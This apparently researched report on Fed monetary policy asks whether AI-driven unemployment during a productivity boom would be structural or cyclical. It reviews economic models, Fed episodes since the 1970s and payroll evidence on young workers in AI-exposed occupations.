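The model shows the direction of interest rates' effect on output more reliably than the size of that effect. In its example, output falls 7 percent in one case and rises 10 percent in another where the long-run real interest rate is only about 0.8 percentage points lower. That almost certainly overstates the effect of interest rates. Fornaro and Wolf call the example illustrative and say they are not predicting a slump. They also point out that if AI raised the economy's long-run growth rate, people might spend and invest more in anticipation, which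 could raise demand.

### Inflation and the zero lower bound

Even in this model, the central bank faces two obstacles. The first supports Cook, because full employment brings higher inflation in the early years. The reason is a simple relation:

price level = labor cost per unit of output / labor's share of income

In the first year of the example, AI raises output per worker by about 0.35 percent, so with steady wages, unit labor costs fall by the same amount. But labor's share falls from 60 to 58.5 percent, a decline of 2.5 percent, so prices have to rise by about 2.2 percent. Firms will employ everyone only if real wages fall, and since employers rarely cut pay in dollars, this happens through higher prices. If the central bank allowed no inflation, employment that year would be about 4 percent too low.

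Cook's tradeoff comes from workers who can't fill the available jobs. Fornaro and Wolf get a tradeoff without any mismatch, because the workers in their model are identical. Their result is also a reason to doubt that rate cuts carry the least inflation risk early in a productivity boom, while wages lag behind. In the model, firms all want more capital at once and there isn't enough of it, so its cost rises and pushes up prices. Inflation falls slightly below target once firms have built enough capital. For AI, the scarce capital would be computing power.

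The early effect on inflation depends on how much AI raises productivity compared with how much labor it replaces. In this model, AI is most inflationary when it replaces many people but barely improves output. If it greatly increases what the economy can produce, it may lower inflation even at the start.

The second obstacle is the zero lower bound. In another version of the example, the safe real interest rate starts at 0.5 percent, and full employment eventually requires a rate slightly below zero. Fornaro and Wolf assume that the central bank can't cut that far, so the economy gets stuck with unemployment and weak investment.

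This result depends heavily on where the paper puts the floor on interest rates. For simplicity, the paper sets it at a *real* rate of zero, but the Fed's actual floor applies to the rate before subtracting inflation. With inflation at 2 percent, a policy rate of zero is a real rate of about −2 percent, which is low enough to escape the trap in the paper's example. The trap is a more serious danger if AI reduces demand by more than the paper assumes or arrives alongside another recession. In early 2026, the policy rate was above 3.5 percent, so the Fed still had room to cut.

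### Cheap credit can also speed automation

Fornaro and Wolf's 2026 model assumes that firms always automate everything they can. Their 2021 paper, *Monetary Policy in the Age of Automation*, where they first argued that automation could cause unemployment through weak demand, does not make that assumption. In that paper, a firm compares the cost of a machine with the cost of a worker before it automates a task. A rate cut raises demand, which creates jobs, but it also makes machines cheaper to finance, so firms automate more tasks and eliminate some jobs.

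Either effect can outweigh the other. The automation effect takes time, because firms have to invest first. It also requires a large, lasting rate cut and a backlog of tasks that firms could automate but haven't yet. Under these conditions, low interest rates in the model can produce a period of high demand with unemployment and below-target inflation.

AI probably fits the last condition, since many firms have yet to adopt tools that already exist. It is less clear that interest rates are holding them back. Subscribing to an AI service takes little borrowing, but building a data center takes a great deal, so a rate cut might work mainly through the supply and price of computing power. It would also raise productivity, and wages with it, so a Fed that kept rates high to protect jobs from AI would give up some of those gains.

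### A preprint that cites Cook

A more pessimistic model appeared on March 11, 2026, two weeks after Cook's speech. Chen (2026), in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, turned a story much like Citrini's into equations. The central one tracks labor's share of income:

change in labor's share = − direct replacement by AI − β × shortfall in demand + new tasks for people

The middle term creates the spiral. When sales disappoint, firms adopt AI faster to protect their margins, and labor's share falls further. The last term raises labor's share, because AI also creates jobs such as checking its output. If new tasks appear fast enough, labor's share doesn't fall.

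Chen cites Cook to support the view that rate cuts are "insufficient," but stresses that this does not mean "useless." Cuts can support demand for a while and keep a fall in incomes from becoming a credit crunch, but they cannot raise labor's share of income or create new tasks. Chen estimates that monetary policy takes one to six months to deploy, compared with one to three years for new government transfers and three to ten years for retraining and other labor-market reforms. If AI displaces workers quickly, rate cuts may be among the few tools available in time.

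The citation obscures a difference between the two arguments, though. Cook worried about unemployment without slack, where a rate cut adds to inflation. The economy Chen describes has plenty of slack, and a cut falls short there because it doesn't address the cause of the weak demand. Chen's judgment of monetary policy also doesn't come from the model, which has no interest rate.

The model's results depend on several strong assumptions. Chen assumes people spend 85 percent of labor income but only 15 percent of capital income, because the equation forces the two figures to add up to 100. Chen acknowledges that empirical estimates for capital income are 30 to 40 percent. If 10 percent of national income moves from labor to capital, consumption falls by 7 percent of national income under Chen's assumption, and by 5 percent if people spend 35 percent of capital income. Chen also chooses the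 strength of the feedback, β. With slow adoption, no feedback and spending that is not concentrated among high earners, the model gives effects as modest as those Daron Acemoglu estimates.

Chen ran the model 2,000 times with different parameter values. In the median run, new tasks absorbed the displaced workers. About 14 percent of runs produced a shortfall in demand of more than 30 percent, but that figure depends on the ranges Chen chose, so it is not an estimate of the probability of a crisis. The condition that separates a stable decline from an explosive one is also doubtful, because the formula in Chen's proof implies that replacing workers faster makes the economy more stable, but Chen concludes the opposite. The paper is useful for showing which assumptions would produce a crisis, but it gives little reason to expect one.

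### When some inflation is worth accepting

Even if Cook is right that rate cuts would raise inflation, cutting could still be the better choice. Guerrieri, Lorenzoni and colleagues (2021) made this case in *Monetary Policy in Times of Structural Reallocation*, a paper for the Fed's annual Jackson Hole conference. They were writing about the recovery from Covid-19, when spending had shifted sharply between industries.

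In their model, demand moves from one sector to another and workers can't immediately follow. Employers in the shrinking sector lay people off instead of cutting wages, while those in the growing sector raise pay to compete for scarce workers. Unemployment and inflation rise together, as in Cook's argument. Yet the best policy is to let inflation go above target for a time, because forcing it back down would destroy too many jobs.

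Inflation helps because it lets relative wages adjust without pay cuts. Suppose pay in growing occupations has to rise by 10 percent relative to pay in shrinking ones, and the two groups are the same size. If nobody takes a pay cut, wages in the growing group must rise by 10 percent, and average wages rise by 5 percent. With productivity growth of 1.5 percent, unit labor costs rise by 3.5 percent, 1.5 percentage points above the rate consistent with 2 percent inflation. The extra inflation can end once relative wages have adjusted, provided people still expect the Fed to return to its target.

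The argument only partly applies to AI. It applies to occupations where people would keep their jobs if their real pay fell somewhat. It hardly applies to Citrini's product manager, who costs $15,000 a month and competes with software that costs $200. Easier money also has a mixed effect on how fast people change occupations. It attracts workers to growing fields by raising pay there, but it also saves jobs in shrinking fields, which gives workers less reason to leave.

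### Where the two cases part

Cook's case and the demand case can start with the same layoffs but lead to different advice because their assumptions about what happens next differ.

| Question | Cook's case | Demand case |
|---|---|---|
| Does spending keep up with what the economy can produce? | Yes, because investment and the spending of those who gain from AI fill the gap | No, because those who gain save much of the income that workers lose |
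| Can displaced workers do the jobs that extra spending would create? | Often not, at least for some years | Mostly yes |
| What does a rate cut mainly do? | Raises inflation | Raises employment |

The first two questions are separate, so the answer to both could be no. In that case, a rate cut would reverse only part of the rise in unemployment before it started adding to inflation.

Cook's warning is more persuasive while firms are investing heavily in AI. The case for rate cuts becomes much stronger if that investment slows after a larger share of income has gone to people who save it.

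## Has the Fed faced this problem before?

The Fed has had to judge several times whether unemployment was structural, and its officials have made mistakes in both directions. In the 1970s, they underestimated the natural rate of unemployment and kept interest rates too low, which contributed to double-digit inflation. After the 2008 financial crisis, some of them blamed a mismatch between workers and jobs for unemployment that was mostly cyclical. The Fed did better in the late 1990s, when Chair Alan Greenspan guessed correctly that a productivity boom would let unemployment fall without raising inflation. But none of these episodes combined a productivity boom with rising unemployment, as Cook's scenario does.

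### The 1970s: too much faith in slack

At the end of the 1960s, leading policymakers thought unemployment could stay at about 4 percent without pushing up inflation. In *Monetary-Policy Rules and the Great Inflation*, Athanasios Orphanides (2002) found that even a sensible estimate of that rate, u*, from that time was too low by an average of more than one percentage point between 1969 and 1979. Herbert Stein, one of President Nixon's economic advisers, later called the belief in the 4 percent figure their biggest mistake.

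The natural rate of unemployment had risen partly because many young people were entering the labor force, and young workers are unemployed more often. Productivity growth also slowed after 1973 to roughly half its earlier postwar rate. The slowdown made labor costs per unit of output grow faster. It also meant the economy could produce less than officials thought, so they mistook weak output for slack.

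The Fed stimulated the economy after two recessions. Unemployment fell from about 6 percent in 1971 to 4.6 percent in October 1973, and from 9 percent in May 1975 to below 6 percent in 1979. Inflation rose sharply each time, as Orphanides (2012) points out in *Discussion of "The United States Labor Market"*. Consumer prices rose by more than 12 percent in 1974 and more than 13 percent in 1979, although jumps in oil prices contributed both times.

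The Fed looks careless in hindsight, but Orphanides found that it did roughly what a modern policy rule would have recommended. He used this version of the Taylor rule:

policy rate = 4 + 1.5 × (expected inflation − 2) + 1.5 × (u* − expected unemployment)

The 4 is the sum of a 2 percent neutral rate and a 2 percent inflation target. The rule prescribes policy rates close to the ones the Fed chose when it is applied to the Fed's forecasts and an estimate of u* from the time, but consistently higher rates when it is applied to today's figures for the same years.

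Under such a rule, a small error in u* can raise inflation a lot. Suppose u* is 6 percent but officials believe it is 5. When unemployment is at 6 percent, the rule sets the policy rate 1.5 points too low, so inflation rises. For each extra point of inflation, the rule raises the policy rate by 1.5 points, but the real rate rises by only half a point. Inflation therefore has to rise by 3 points, to 5 percent, before policy is tight enough to stop the increase. The Fed's inflation forecasts were also about a point too low, which by the same arithmetic adds another 3 points. Together, the two errors take inflation to 8 percent, not far from the decade's average of about 7.

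Orphanides also estimated that the Fed eventually raised the policy rate by about 1.5 points for each extra point of inflation it forecast, and cut it by about 2 points for each extra point of unemployment it forecast. Those are almost exactly the responses in the balanced-approach rule that the Fed still publishes. If AI raised u* from 4.3 to 5.8 percent and the FOMC followed that rule without ever noticing the change, inflation would settle at 8 percent. The FOMC would surely notice long before then, but the example shows why a persistent error does much more harm than a temporary one.

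Romer and Romer (2012), in *The Most Dangerous Idea in Federal Reserve History*, blame officials' pessimism about what monetary policy could do more than their estimate of u*. When inflation did not fall in the recession of 1969–70, Arthur Burns, the Fed's chair, decided that inflation hardly responded to unemployment, rather than concluding that u* was higher than he had thought. In May 1971, a Fed economist told the FOMC to regard rising costs as "a structural problem not amenable to macro-economic measures." Burns called for incomes policies, meaning direct government action to hold down wages and prices, and Nixon imposed a wage and price freeze that August.

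Cook's speech has an uncomfortable similarity to Burns's reasoning, since she too suggested that policies outside the Fed might suit a problem better than interest rates. But Burns was giving up on inflation, and his reasoning led to lower rates, while Cook doubted how far the Fed could reduce unemployment, and her reasoning leads to higher rates.

If AI does raise u*, the FOMC could mistake the resulting unemployment for slack and fuel inflation, as it did in the 1970s. Slower productivity growth added to inflation then, whereas an AI boom might hold inflation down until wages caught up. That would give the FOMC more time to correct the error, but it could also hide the error.

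### The late 1990s: a productivity boom that created jobs

By mid-1996, unemployment had fallen to about 5.5 percent, below most officials' estimates of the natural rate of unemployment (u*), and many on the FOMC wanted to raise the policy rate before inflation picked up. Greenspan suspected that information technology was raising productivity faster than the statistics showed. *Monetary Policy in a Changing Economy* (Powell, 2018) describes Greenspan's strategy as, in effect, waiting one more meeting and raising rates if there were clearer signs of inflation.

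The signs didn't come. The FOMC raised the policy rate only once between mid-1996 and late 1998, and consumer price inflation fell from about 3 percent in 1996 to 1.6 percent in 1998. Unemployment reached 4 percent at the end of 1999. Looking back as Fed chair, Powell said later estimates show slack in 1996 and early 1997, when the labor market had seemed tight. U* was lower than officials believed, and the economy could grow faster.

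Cook fears that an AI boom could raise unemployment, but the late-1990s boom reduced it. Output grew by more than 4 percent a year while output per hour grew by between 2 and 3 percent, so employers needed more hours of work. Households were spending freely as share prices rose, and firms were investing heavily in computers and networks. Wages also took time to catch up with productivity, which made hiring profitable and kept inflation down.

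The new technology eliminated some jobs, but it replaced fewer kinds of work than AI may, and it created plenty of jobs for people to install, program and use it. Axios' *Why the AI economy might not be 1990s redux* (2025) notes that AI executives predict many current jobs will disappear faster than entirely new ones emerge. If they are right, output per hour could grow faster than output, which would reduce the total hours worked.

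An aging workforce also helped lower unemployment in the 1990s, a benefit that AI will not bring. The baby boomers whose arrival in the labor force had raised u* in the 1970s were now in mid-career, when people are less likely to be unemployed. According to NBER's *The U.S. Labor Market* (2013), a summary of research by Edward Lazear and James Spletzer, changes in the age of the workforce after November 1982 lowered unemployment by 0.8 percentage points over the next three decades.

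Greenspan mostly declined to raise interest rates during the productivity boom of the 1990s, though people often cite his success as a reason for low rates during an AI boom, including Kevin Warsh, now the Fed's chair. Market Realist's *Trump's Fed chair pick says AI can help reduce interest rates* reports that the policy rate was about 5 percent in the 1990s, with inflation between 2 and 3 percent, so the real rate was fairly high. It quotes the economist Michael Pearce as saying that recognizing the boom had not been an argument for cutting rates to a level that would stimulate the economy.

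Greenspan's Fed did eventually tighten, raising the policy rate from 4.75 to 6.5 percent starting in mid-1999, according to Market Realist's *Trump believes AI can recreate the 1990s economic boom* (2026). By then the boom was no longer a surprise. Austan Goolsbee, president of the Chicago Fed, argued in May 2026 that this matters a great deal, according to Axios' *Why an AI productivity boom could justify higher rates* (2026). An unexpected rise in productivity, as in 1995, adds to supply before demand has adjusted. When people expect the rise to continue, as in 1999, they can spend the gains before they arrive, which raises inflation. AI looks more like 1999, because firms are already spending vast sums in anticipation of the gains.

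### 2010 to 2019: too little faith in slack

The 2007–09 recession raised unemployment from 4.4 percent to a peak of 10 percent in October 2009. The FOMC cut its policy rate nearly to zero, but unemployment was still 9.5 percent in July 2010. The next month, Minneapolis Fed president Narayana Kocherlakota offered an explanation in a speech titled *Inside the FOMC*.

Kocherlakota had noticed a change in the Beveridge curve, the relation between job openings and unemployment. Unemployment usually falls when openings rise, but the job openings rate had risen by about 20 percent in a year, and unemployment had gone up slightly. He concluded that employers couldn't find suitable workers for their open jobs. Low interest rates could make factories want to hire, he said, but the Fed had no way to "transform construction workers into manufacturing workers."

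To measure the mismatch, Kocherlakota fitted a model to unemployment and job openings from 2000 to 2007. The model also matched the figures for June 2008 well. But given the number of openings in June 2010, it implied unemployment of only about 6.5 percent, 3 points below the actual rate. He attributed the gap to mismatch and said that mismatch accounted for most of the existing unemployment. His numbers support a narrower claim, because 3 points was about two-thirds of the *increase* in unemployment since the recession began, but less than a third of all unemployment.

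Another Reserve Bank president, whom Romer and Romer quote without naming, said it would be hard to turn a carpenter into a nurse and that "monetary policy can't retrain people." Cook makes a similar point about education and workforce policy. Warsh, then a Fed governor, objected to some of the Fed's efforts to push down rates and warned that inflation would soon accelerate (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), but it did not.

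#### How much of it was mismatch?

Lazear and Spletzer (2012), in *The United States Labor Market*, concluded that the rise in unemployment was cyclical. Mismatch between the unemployed and the available jobs increased during the recession but fell just as fast afterward. Construction accounted for 19.4 percent of the rise in unemployment and 21.5 percent of the decline, so the industry was recovering along with the rest of the economy. Even industries with low unemployment had more job seekers than openings. Retraining construction workers as nurses would not have got them jobs right away, because there were already unemployed nurses.

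In *Mismatch Unemployment* (2012), Sahin, Song and colleagues found a larger but still limited role for mismatch. They compared where people were looking for work with where they would look if they could move freely between occupations and industries. They then calculated how many hires were lost because people were searching in the wrong ones, and how much that raised unemployment. Of the 5.4-percentage-point rise in unemployment between 2006 and October 2009, mismatch between broad industries explained about 0.75 points and mismatch between detailed occupations a little over 1.5. Geographic mismatch had no significant effect.

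Sahin and colleagues estimated that mismatch explained at most a third of the increase in unemployment. This is an upper limit because the comparison ignores the cost of retraining or moving, which would keep some people where they are even in an efficient labor market. Marginal Revolution's *Was there mismatch unemployment during the Great Recession?* (2014) presented the finding as support for those who had been mocked for claiming that mismatch played a limited role. That is fair, but Sahin and colleagues also found that mismatch fell throughout 2010. Much of it was a product of the slump, so stronger demand could help to reduce it.

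Orphanides was not convinced that the problem was cyclical. Responding to Lazear and Spletzer at the Fed's Jackson Hole conference in September 2012, he said nobody could tell from labor-market data alone whether the shift in the Beveridge curve was permanent. Policymakers in the 1970s had seen little evidence of structural change either. He also asked why inflation had not fallen further if there was so much slack.

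With unemployment at 9.5 percent in 2010 and a natural rate (u*) of 5 percent, the anchored Phillips curve with a slope of 0.3 predicts inflation of about 0.65 percent. If Kocherlakota's 3 points of mismatch had raised u* to 8 percent, the curve would predict 1.55 percent. Actual inflation was just over 1 percent, about halfway between the two predictions. Because the curve is so flat, inflation data could not quickly show which value of u* was right.

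#### Kocherlakota changes his mind

Kocherlakota was one of three Reserve Bank presidents on the FOMC who dissented against further easing in August and September 2011, according to Beckner (2012). A year later, he reversed his position. In *Planning for Liftoff*, Kocherlakota (2012) proposed keeping the policy rate near zero until unemployment, then 8.1 percent, fell below 5.5 percent, as long as the inflation outlook stayed at or below 2.25 percent.

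In *Better Policy through Better Communication*, Kocherlakota (2013) gave two reasons for the change in his view. Research that examined structural causes one at a time could explain only 1 to 1.5 percentage points of the rise in unemployment, and inflation in 2012 had come in well below his forecast. He still thought structural causes mattered, but gave them less weight. His 2010 prediction that unemployment would stay above 8 percent into 2012 had been correct, but a long shortage of demand produced the same result, which is a reason not to judge a diagnosis by one forecast.

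Kocherlakota's views had not controlled policy, but he later concluded that the FOMC as a whole had also been too cautious. In *Two Kinds of Monetary Policymaking Errors* (2016), he cites the committee's projections from late 2009 and late 2010. The median participant thought that, with appropriate policy, unemployment would still be about 7 percent three years later and inflation only 1.5 percent. Both were reasons for more stimulus. The zero lower bound made that harder to provide, though the Fed could still buy bonds or promise to keep rates low for longer.

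Unemployment fell much further than either side had expected. It was 3.9 percent when Powell spoke in August 2018, and inflation had only just returned to about 2 percent after six years mostly below it. Many forecasters had cut their estimates of the natural rate of unemployment (u*) by about a percentage point since the end of 2013. In late 2019, unemployment reached 3.5 percent with inflation below target. Part of the early decline came from people leaving the labor force, but by late 2019 the share of 25-to-54-year-olds with jobs was back to about its 2007 level.

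This outcome shows that the damage was not permanent and that the Fed could support a long recovery without high inflation. It does not rule out a mismatch in 2010, since workers had nine years to adjust.

#### Why AI could turn out differently

Cook's argument closely resembles Kocherlakota's, and his experience is the best historical reason to doubt hers. But the circumstances differ in ways that favor her. In mid-2010, output per person was still about 3.2 percent below its level before the recession and inflation was about 1 percent, both signs of weak demand. Cook described strong growth, at a time when inflation was nearly 3 percent.

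Jobs that AI takes over are also less likely to come back than construction jobs were. Builders rehired carpenters once people wanted houses again, but a firm that has switched to software has little reason to rehire its bookkeepers. Displaced workers may need to change occupation, which fewer people had to do after 2009 than Kocherlakota thought. Sahin and colleagues found that mismatch contributed most to unemployment among college graduates, whose jobs are among the most exposed to AI.

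### The cost of being wrong

The three episodes differ from Cook's scenario in the direction of productivity, unemployment or both.

| Episode | Productivity growth | Unemployment | Estimates of u* at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970s | Slowed | Higher on average than in the 1960s | Too low |
| Late 1990s | Rose | Fell | Too high |
| 2010–2019 | Weak | Fell from a very high level | Mostly too high |
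| Cook's scenario | Rises | Rises | Too low if the Fed misses a rise in u* |

If the Fed treats unemployment as structural too early, it leaves people out of work who could have had jobs. Kocherlakota's 3-point estimate of mismatch was 1.5 to 2 points higher than the estimates in the research he later relied on. Powell calculated that each percentage point of unemployment represented about 1.6 million jobs in 2018, so if the Fed had acted on Kocherlakota's original estimate, it could have left roughly 2.5 to 3 million people unemployed unnecessarily. The longer that lasted, the more of them might have lost skills or stopped looking for work.

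If the Fed treats structural unemployment as cyclical for too long, it causes inflation and eventually job losses. People had come to expect high inflation by the time the Fed under Paul Volcker set out to end the inflation of the 1970s. Unemployment rose to 10.8 percent in late 1982 before the Fed brought inflation back under control.

Romer and Romer think the Fed has done more harm by underestimating monetary policy than by overestimating it. Their most striking example is from 1937, when the FOMC said that action against a new recession "should be taken outside the field of the System's various monetary powers." The economy was still deeply depressed, and the Fed had helped cause the recession by tightening policy. Cook's claim is more limited, since she saw a role for monetary policy, but this history is a good reason to ask for strong evidence before concluding that rate cuts would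 fail.

Sometimes that evidence exists. In *Planning for Liftoff*, Kocherlakota noted that Swedish policymakers eventually concluded, correctly in his view, that the country's financial crisis in the early 1990s had permanently damaged its labor market. Sahin and colleagues also mention Europe's high unemployment in the 1980s. Mismatch explained little of it, but theories that combined new technology with rigid labor-market rules explained it better. This suggests that how much AI raises u* will depend on both what the technology can do and how easily people can change jobs.

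When the Fed is unsure which mistake it is making, it could start with a principle Powell cited in his 2018 speech. The economist William Brainard argued that policymakers who are uncertain about the effects of their actions should usually do somewhat less than they otherwise would. If unemployment rose during an AI boom, that would mean cutting rates by less than a policy rule prescribes, then cutting further if inflation stayed low. Powell made an exception for a severe crisis or a policy rate stuck near zero, when the Fed should act forcefully. He made another for when inflation expectations threaten to drift, because a weak response could make things worse.

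A gradual approach suited Greenspan because inflation was low and falling while he waited. Cook's Fed had less room for error. The Atlantic Council's *The Greenspan legacy* warns that similar patience could repeat the Fed's mistake in 2021, after which inflation reached 9.1 percent in June 2022. If inflation rose after a rate cut, the FOMC would also have to determine whether the labor market or something else, such as energy prices, had caused it.

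## Is AI raising unemployment so far, and how would the Fed know?

AI has probably reduced the hiring of young people in some of the occupations whose work it does best, but it has not visibly raised the overall U.S. unemployment rate. The rate was 4.0 percent in November 2026, down from the 4.3 percent Cook cited in February. Most of the signs economists use to detect structural unemployment suggest a slow recovery instead, though a couple are inconclusive.

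### The evidence Cook pointed to

Cook gave no figures or sources for her two early signs, weaker demand for coders and higher unemployment among recent graduates. The clearest figures on coders come from payroll records. The industry blog Digital Applied (2026), summarizing Stanford research, reports that employment of young software developers fell nearly 20 percent from its peak. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research notes that employment of older workers in the same kinds of jobs held steady or grew.

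The usual source on recent graduates is the New York Fed, which tracks people aged 22 to 27 with a bachelor's degree. It put their unemployment rate at 5.8 percent in early 2025, when the national rate was a little over 4 percent. Older graduates are doing much better. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), unemployment in October was 2.6 percent among people aged 25 and over with a bachelor's degree and 3.8 percent among those who stopped at high school. In both of Cook's examples, the main difficulty is getting a first job.

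Cook said only that graduate unemployment had risen "at a time when" some employers were using AI for entry-level work. Other things changed in the same period. The Fed began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released. Technology firms had hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back. Firms in general also began to lay off fewer people and hire less, which hurts people looking for their first job.

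Rate cuts help graduates who are unemployed because of high interest rates or weak demand more than those whose work software now does, so the cause of their unemployment matters for Cook's argument.

### What the payroll records show

Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford started the current debate in August 2025 with a paper on young workers in occupations exposed to AI. In an update a year later, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), they report that 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations hold 19 percent fewer jobs than they would if their employment had grown as fast as that of people the same age in less-exposed work. They found no such gap among experienced workers.

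The full paper, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026), uses monthly records from ADP, a large payroll company. The main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month. The researchers sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could speed up or take over. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. The 19 percent figure comes from those two numbers, since 0.89/1.10 is 0.81.

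By the same measure, the gap was 15 percent in July 2025. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) reported 16 percent in their November version but used a different method that adjusted for changes at each firm, so that figure isn't part of the same series.

The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people. Young workers' rate of leaving their jobs fell in both the most and the least exposed occupations, and by at least as much in the most exposed. Most of the people who account for the 19 percent were never hired, rather than losing a job to software, and some of them may never have counted as unemployed.

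The strongest sign that AI is involved is that young workers' employment fell most in occupations where people handed whole tasks over to AI. The pattern weakened steadily with age. In occupations where people mainly used AI as an aid, employment was flat or rising. The usage data come from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude and publishes figures on whether users in each line of work ask Claude to do a task for them or to help them do it.

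Brynjolfsson and colleagues also tested rival explanations. Leaving out computer occupations barely changed the result, so over-hiring of programmers is unlikely to explain it. To test the others, they compared the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, adjusting for one factor at a time.

| Adjustment | Employment growth of 22- to 25-year-olds, most exposed minus least exposed occupations |
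|---|---|
| None | −18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points |
| Suitability for remote work | −15 points |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9 points |
| All three | −8 points (not statistically significant) |

The interest-rate check is weaker than it looks because it relies on a pre-2020 measure that mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss how higher rates affected office work. The timing is more persuasive, because the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked.

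Education is a bigger problem, because adjusting for it halves the gap. Something other than AI may have hurt young graduates, such as the disruption to their schooling during the pandemic. Or AI may be hurting graduates in particular, since language models are good at the kind of written-down knowledge that colleges teach. The data can't separate these two explanations, so AI's share of the gap could be anywhere from modest to nearly all of it.

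Part of the decline also reverses an earlier boom. In the early pandemic, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed. It has since fallen by about 30 points, which leaves it about 17 points below its pre-pandemic level. Most of that 17-point drop came after ChatGPT's release.

The most serious doubt is about the size of the effect. In the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations grew by only 2.2 points from 2022 to 2024, compared with 13.2 points in the ADP data. Given the margin of error, the survey's increase might have been zero. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial firms, where both show a gap of more than 20 points. They differ in education, health care and public administration, partly because the Census Bureau changed how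 it weights the survey. The effect in offices looks real, but 19 percent is probably too high for the country as a whole.

### Studies that find less

Several other studies from 2026 give AI a smaller role. Morgan Frank and colleagues found that jobs exposed to AI were already getting worse before ChatGPT. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler, who used online professional profiles and job postings, found that much of the link between AI exposure and weak junior hiring disappeared once they accounted for remote work. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues copied that method as closely as they could with ADP's records, the link remained. The results probably differ because the data do, and nobody has settled which data are better. William Rodgers and Alice Louise Kassens, writing for the St. Louis Fed, blame the business cycle, because a general slowdown in hiring is hardest on people who haven't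 started a career.

A March 2026 Anthropic study found only a small, statistically insignificant difference in unemployment between workers exposed to AI and those insulated from it, according to Digital Applied. It also found a 14 percent drop in the rate at which 22- to 25-year-olds were finding jobs in exposed occupations, but this was only marginally significant.

These results are more consistent with the Stanford ones than the headlines suggest. A graduate who can't get a programming job may work in a shop or go back to college, so employment of young programmers can fall without unemployment rising. Government payroll data show a hiring pattern similar to ADP's. In a Census Bureau working paper, Tucker found that fewer young people were entering exposed industries and that interest rates played only a limited role.

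There is less evidence of layoffs. Benjamin Hyman and colleagues found suggestive signs of more layoffs among college-educated workers exposed to AI in California, which would be closer to the displacement Cook described. If the same pattern appeared in other states, it would be more worrying than the hiring gap.

AI use was also still limited at the start of the year. Barr cited a Census survey in which 17 percent of businesses, and about 30 percent of those with more than 250 employees, reported using AI in December 2025. He thought the research so far fit a gradual spread of AI better than a "jobless boom." Cook similarly said in May that there was no conclusive evidence yet of AI-related job losses coming before job gains, in *The Opportunities and Risks AI Presents for the Economy and Financial System* (Cook, 2026). In September, she still saw limited evidence of widespread disruption,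 according to *Fed's Cook warns AI's inflationary pressure to continue in the near-term* (Irwin, 2026).

### The labor market as a whole

US employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000 (Rainey 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). The unemployment rate still fell by 0.1 percentage points, to 4.0 percent.

November's loss of 6,000 jobs is hard to tell apart from modest growth, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics treats a monthly change as statistically significant only if it is larger than about 122,000. *U.S. economy surprisingly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (Brown, 2026) shows that monthly figures varied widely all year, from a loss of 156,000 in February to a gain of 214,000 in March. The largest losses in November were in leisure and hospitality, which is not where AI is expected to affect jobs first.

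The labor economist Guy Berger explains that unemployment can fall with so little hiring because the number of people available for work is growing slowly. The country therefore needs few new jobs to keep unemployment steady. Berger (2026), in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*, calculates that employers added an average of 47,000 jobs a month over the latest three months, enough to bring unemployment down slightly. He thinks the job market has been slowly improving all year.

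There was also no wave of layoffs in the months after Cook's speech. She said in May that new claims for unemployment insurance were low and stable, despite some high-profile announcements of job cuts. But layoffs are a poor measure of AI's effect because they leave out the graduates firms decided not to hire.

Unemployment has fallen since February, so Cook's premise has not yet come true. In May, she described strong growth, with productivity rising faster than before the pandemic, so the boom may have arrived without the unemployment. This makes her warning less urgent but doesn't refute it, because she was describing what would happen if AI raised unemployment during a boom, and nothing since February has tested that.

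AI could have eliminated jobs even though unemployment is low. Without AI, the unemployment rate might have been even lower, or it might have been higher, since building data centers and the machines inside them creates work. Manufacturers added 101,000 jobs between December 2025 and October 2026, including some in computers and electronics.

The Stanford figures give a rough ceiling on how much AI could have raised unemployment by reducing jobs for young workers. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10 percent of the ADP sample, and 57 percent of them worked in the two most exposed groups of occupations in November 2022. A shortfall of 21 percent of those jobs is at most about 1.2 percent of all jobs (0.10 × 0.57 × 0.21). If AI caused the entire shortfall, and every missing job meant one more unemployed person, the unemployment rate would be a little over 1 percentage point higher than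 without AI.

The true effect is almost certainly much smaller. Many of those young people found other work or stayed in education, AI may not be the main cause, and the gap in the national survey was only a sixth as large. An effect of 0.2 points would mean about 340,000 unemployed people, but the Fed could not detect it in the monthly figures. The Bureau of Labor Statistics considers a change in its household survey's count of employed people statistically significant only if it is at least about 650,000.

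### Telling structural from cyclical unemployment

If unemployment does start to rise, the FOMC will have to judge whether the cause is weak spending or a mismatch between workers and jobs. It cannot determine this from any single statistic, but several should move differently depending on the cause.

| Sign | If spending is too weak | If workers don't match the jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Job openings | Fall as unemployment rises | Hold up or rise as unemployment rises |
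| Wage growth | Slows | Holds up, especially where workers are scarce |
| Inflation | Slows | Holds up or rises |
| Length of unemployment | Rises, then falls as hiring recovers | Stays long after hiring recovers |
| Participation in the labor force | Dips, then recovers | Stays low as some people give up |

#### Job openings

Economists learned from a dispute in the 1980s to look at job openings. In 1982, David Lilien noticed that US unemployment tended to be high when some industries were growing much faster than others. He concluded that much of the unemployment of the 1970s came from workers moving out of shrinking industries. In *Cyclical Unemployment* (1986), Katharine Abraham and Lawrence Katz replied that an ordinary recession would produce the same pattern, because it hits car factories much harder than hospitals.

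Abraham and Katz suggested checking job openings. If workers were moving between industries, the growing ones would be advertising for staff, and openings would rise along with unemployment. If spending was weak, openings would fall. They used an index of help-wanted advertising, and it fell, which pointed to weak spending.

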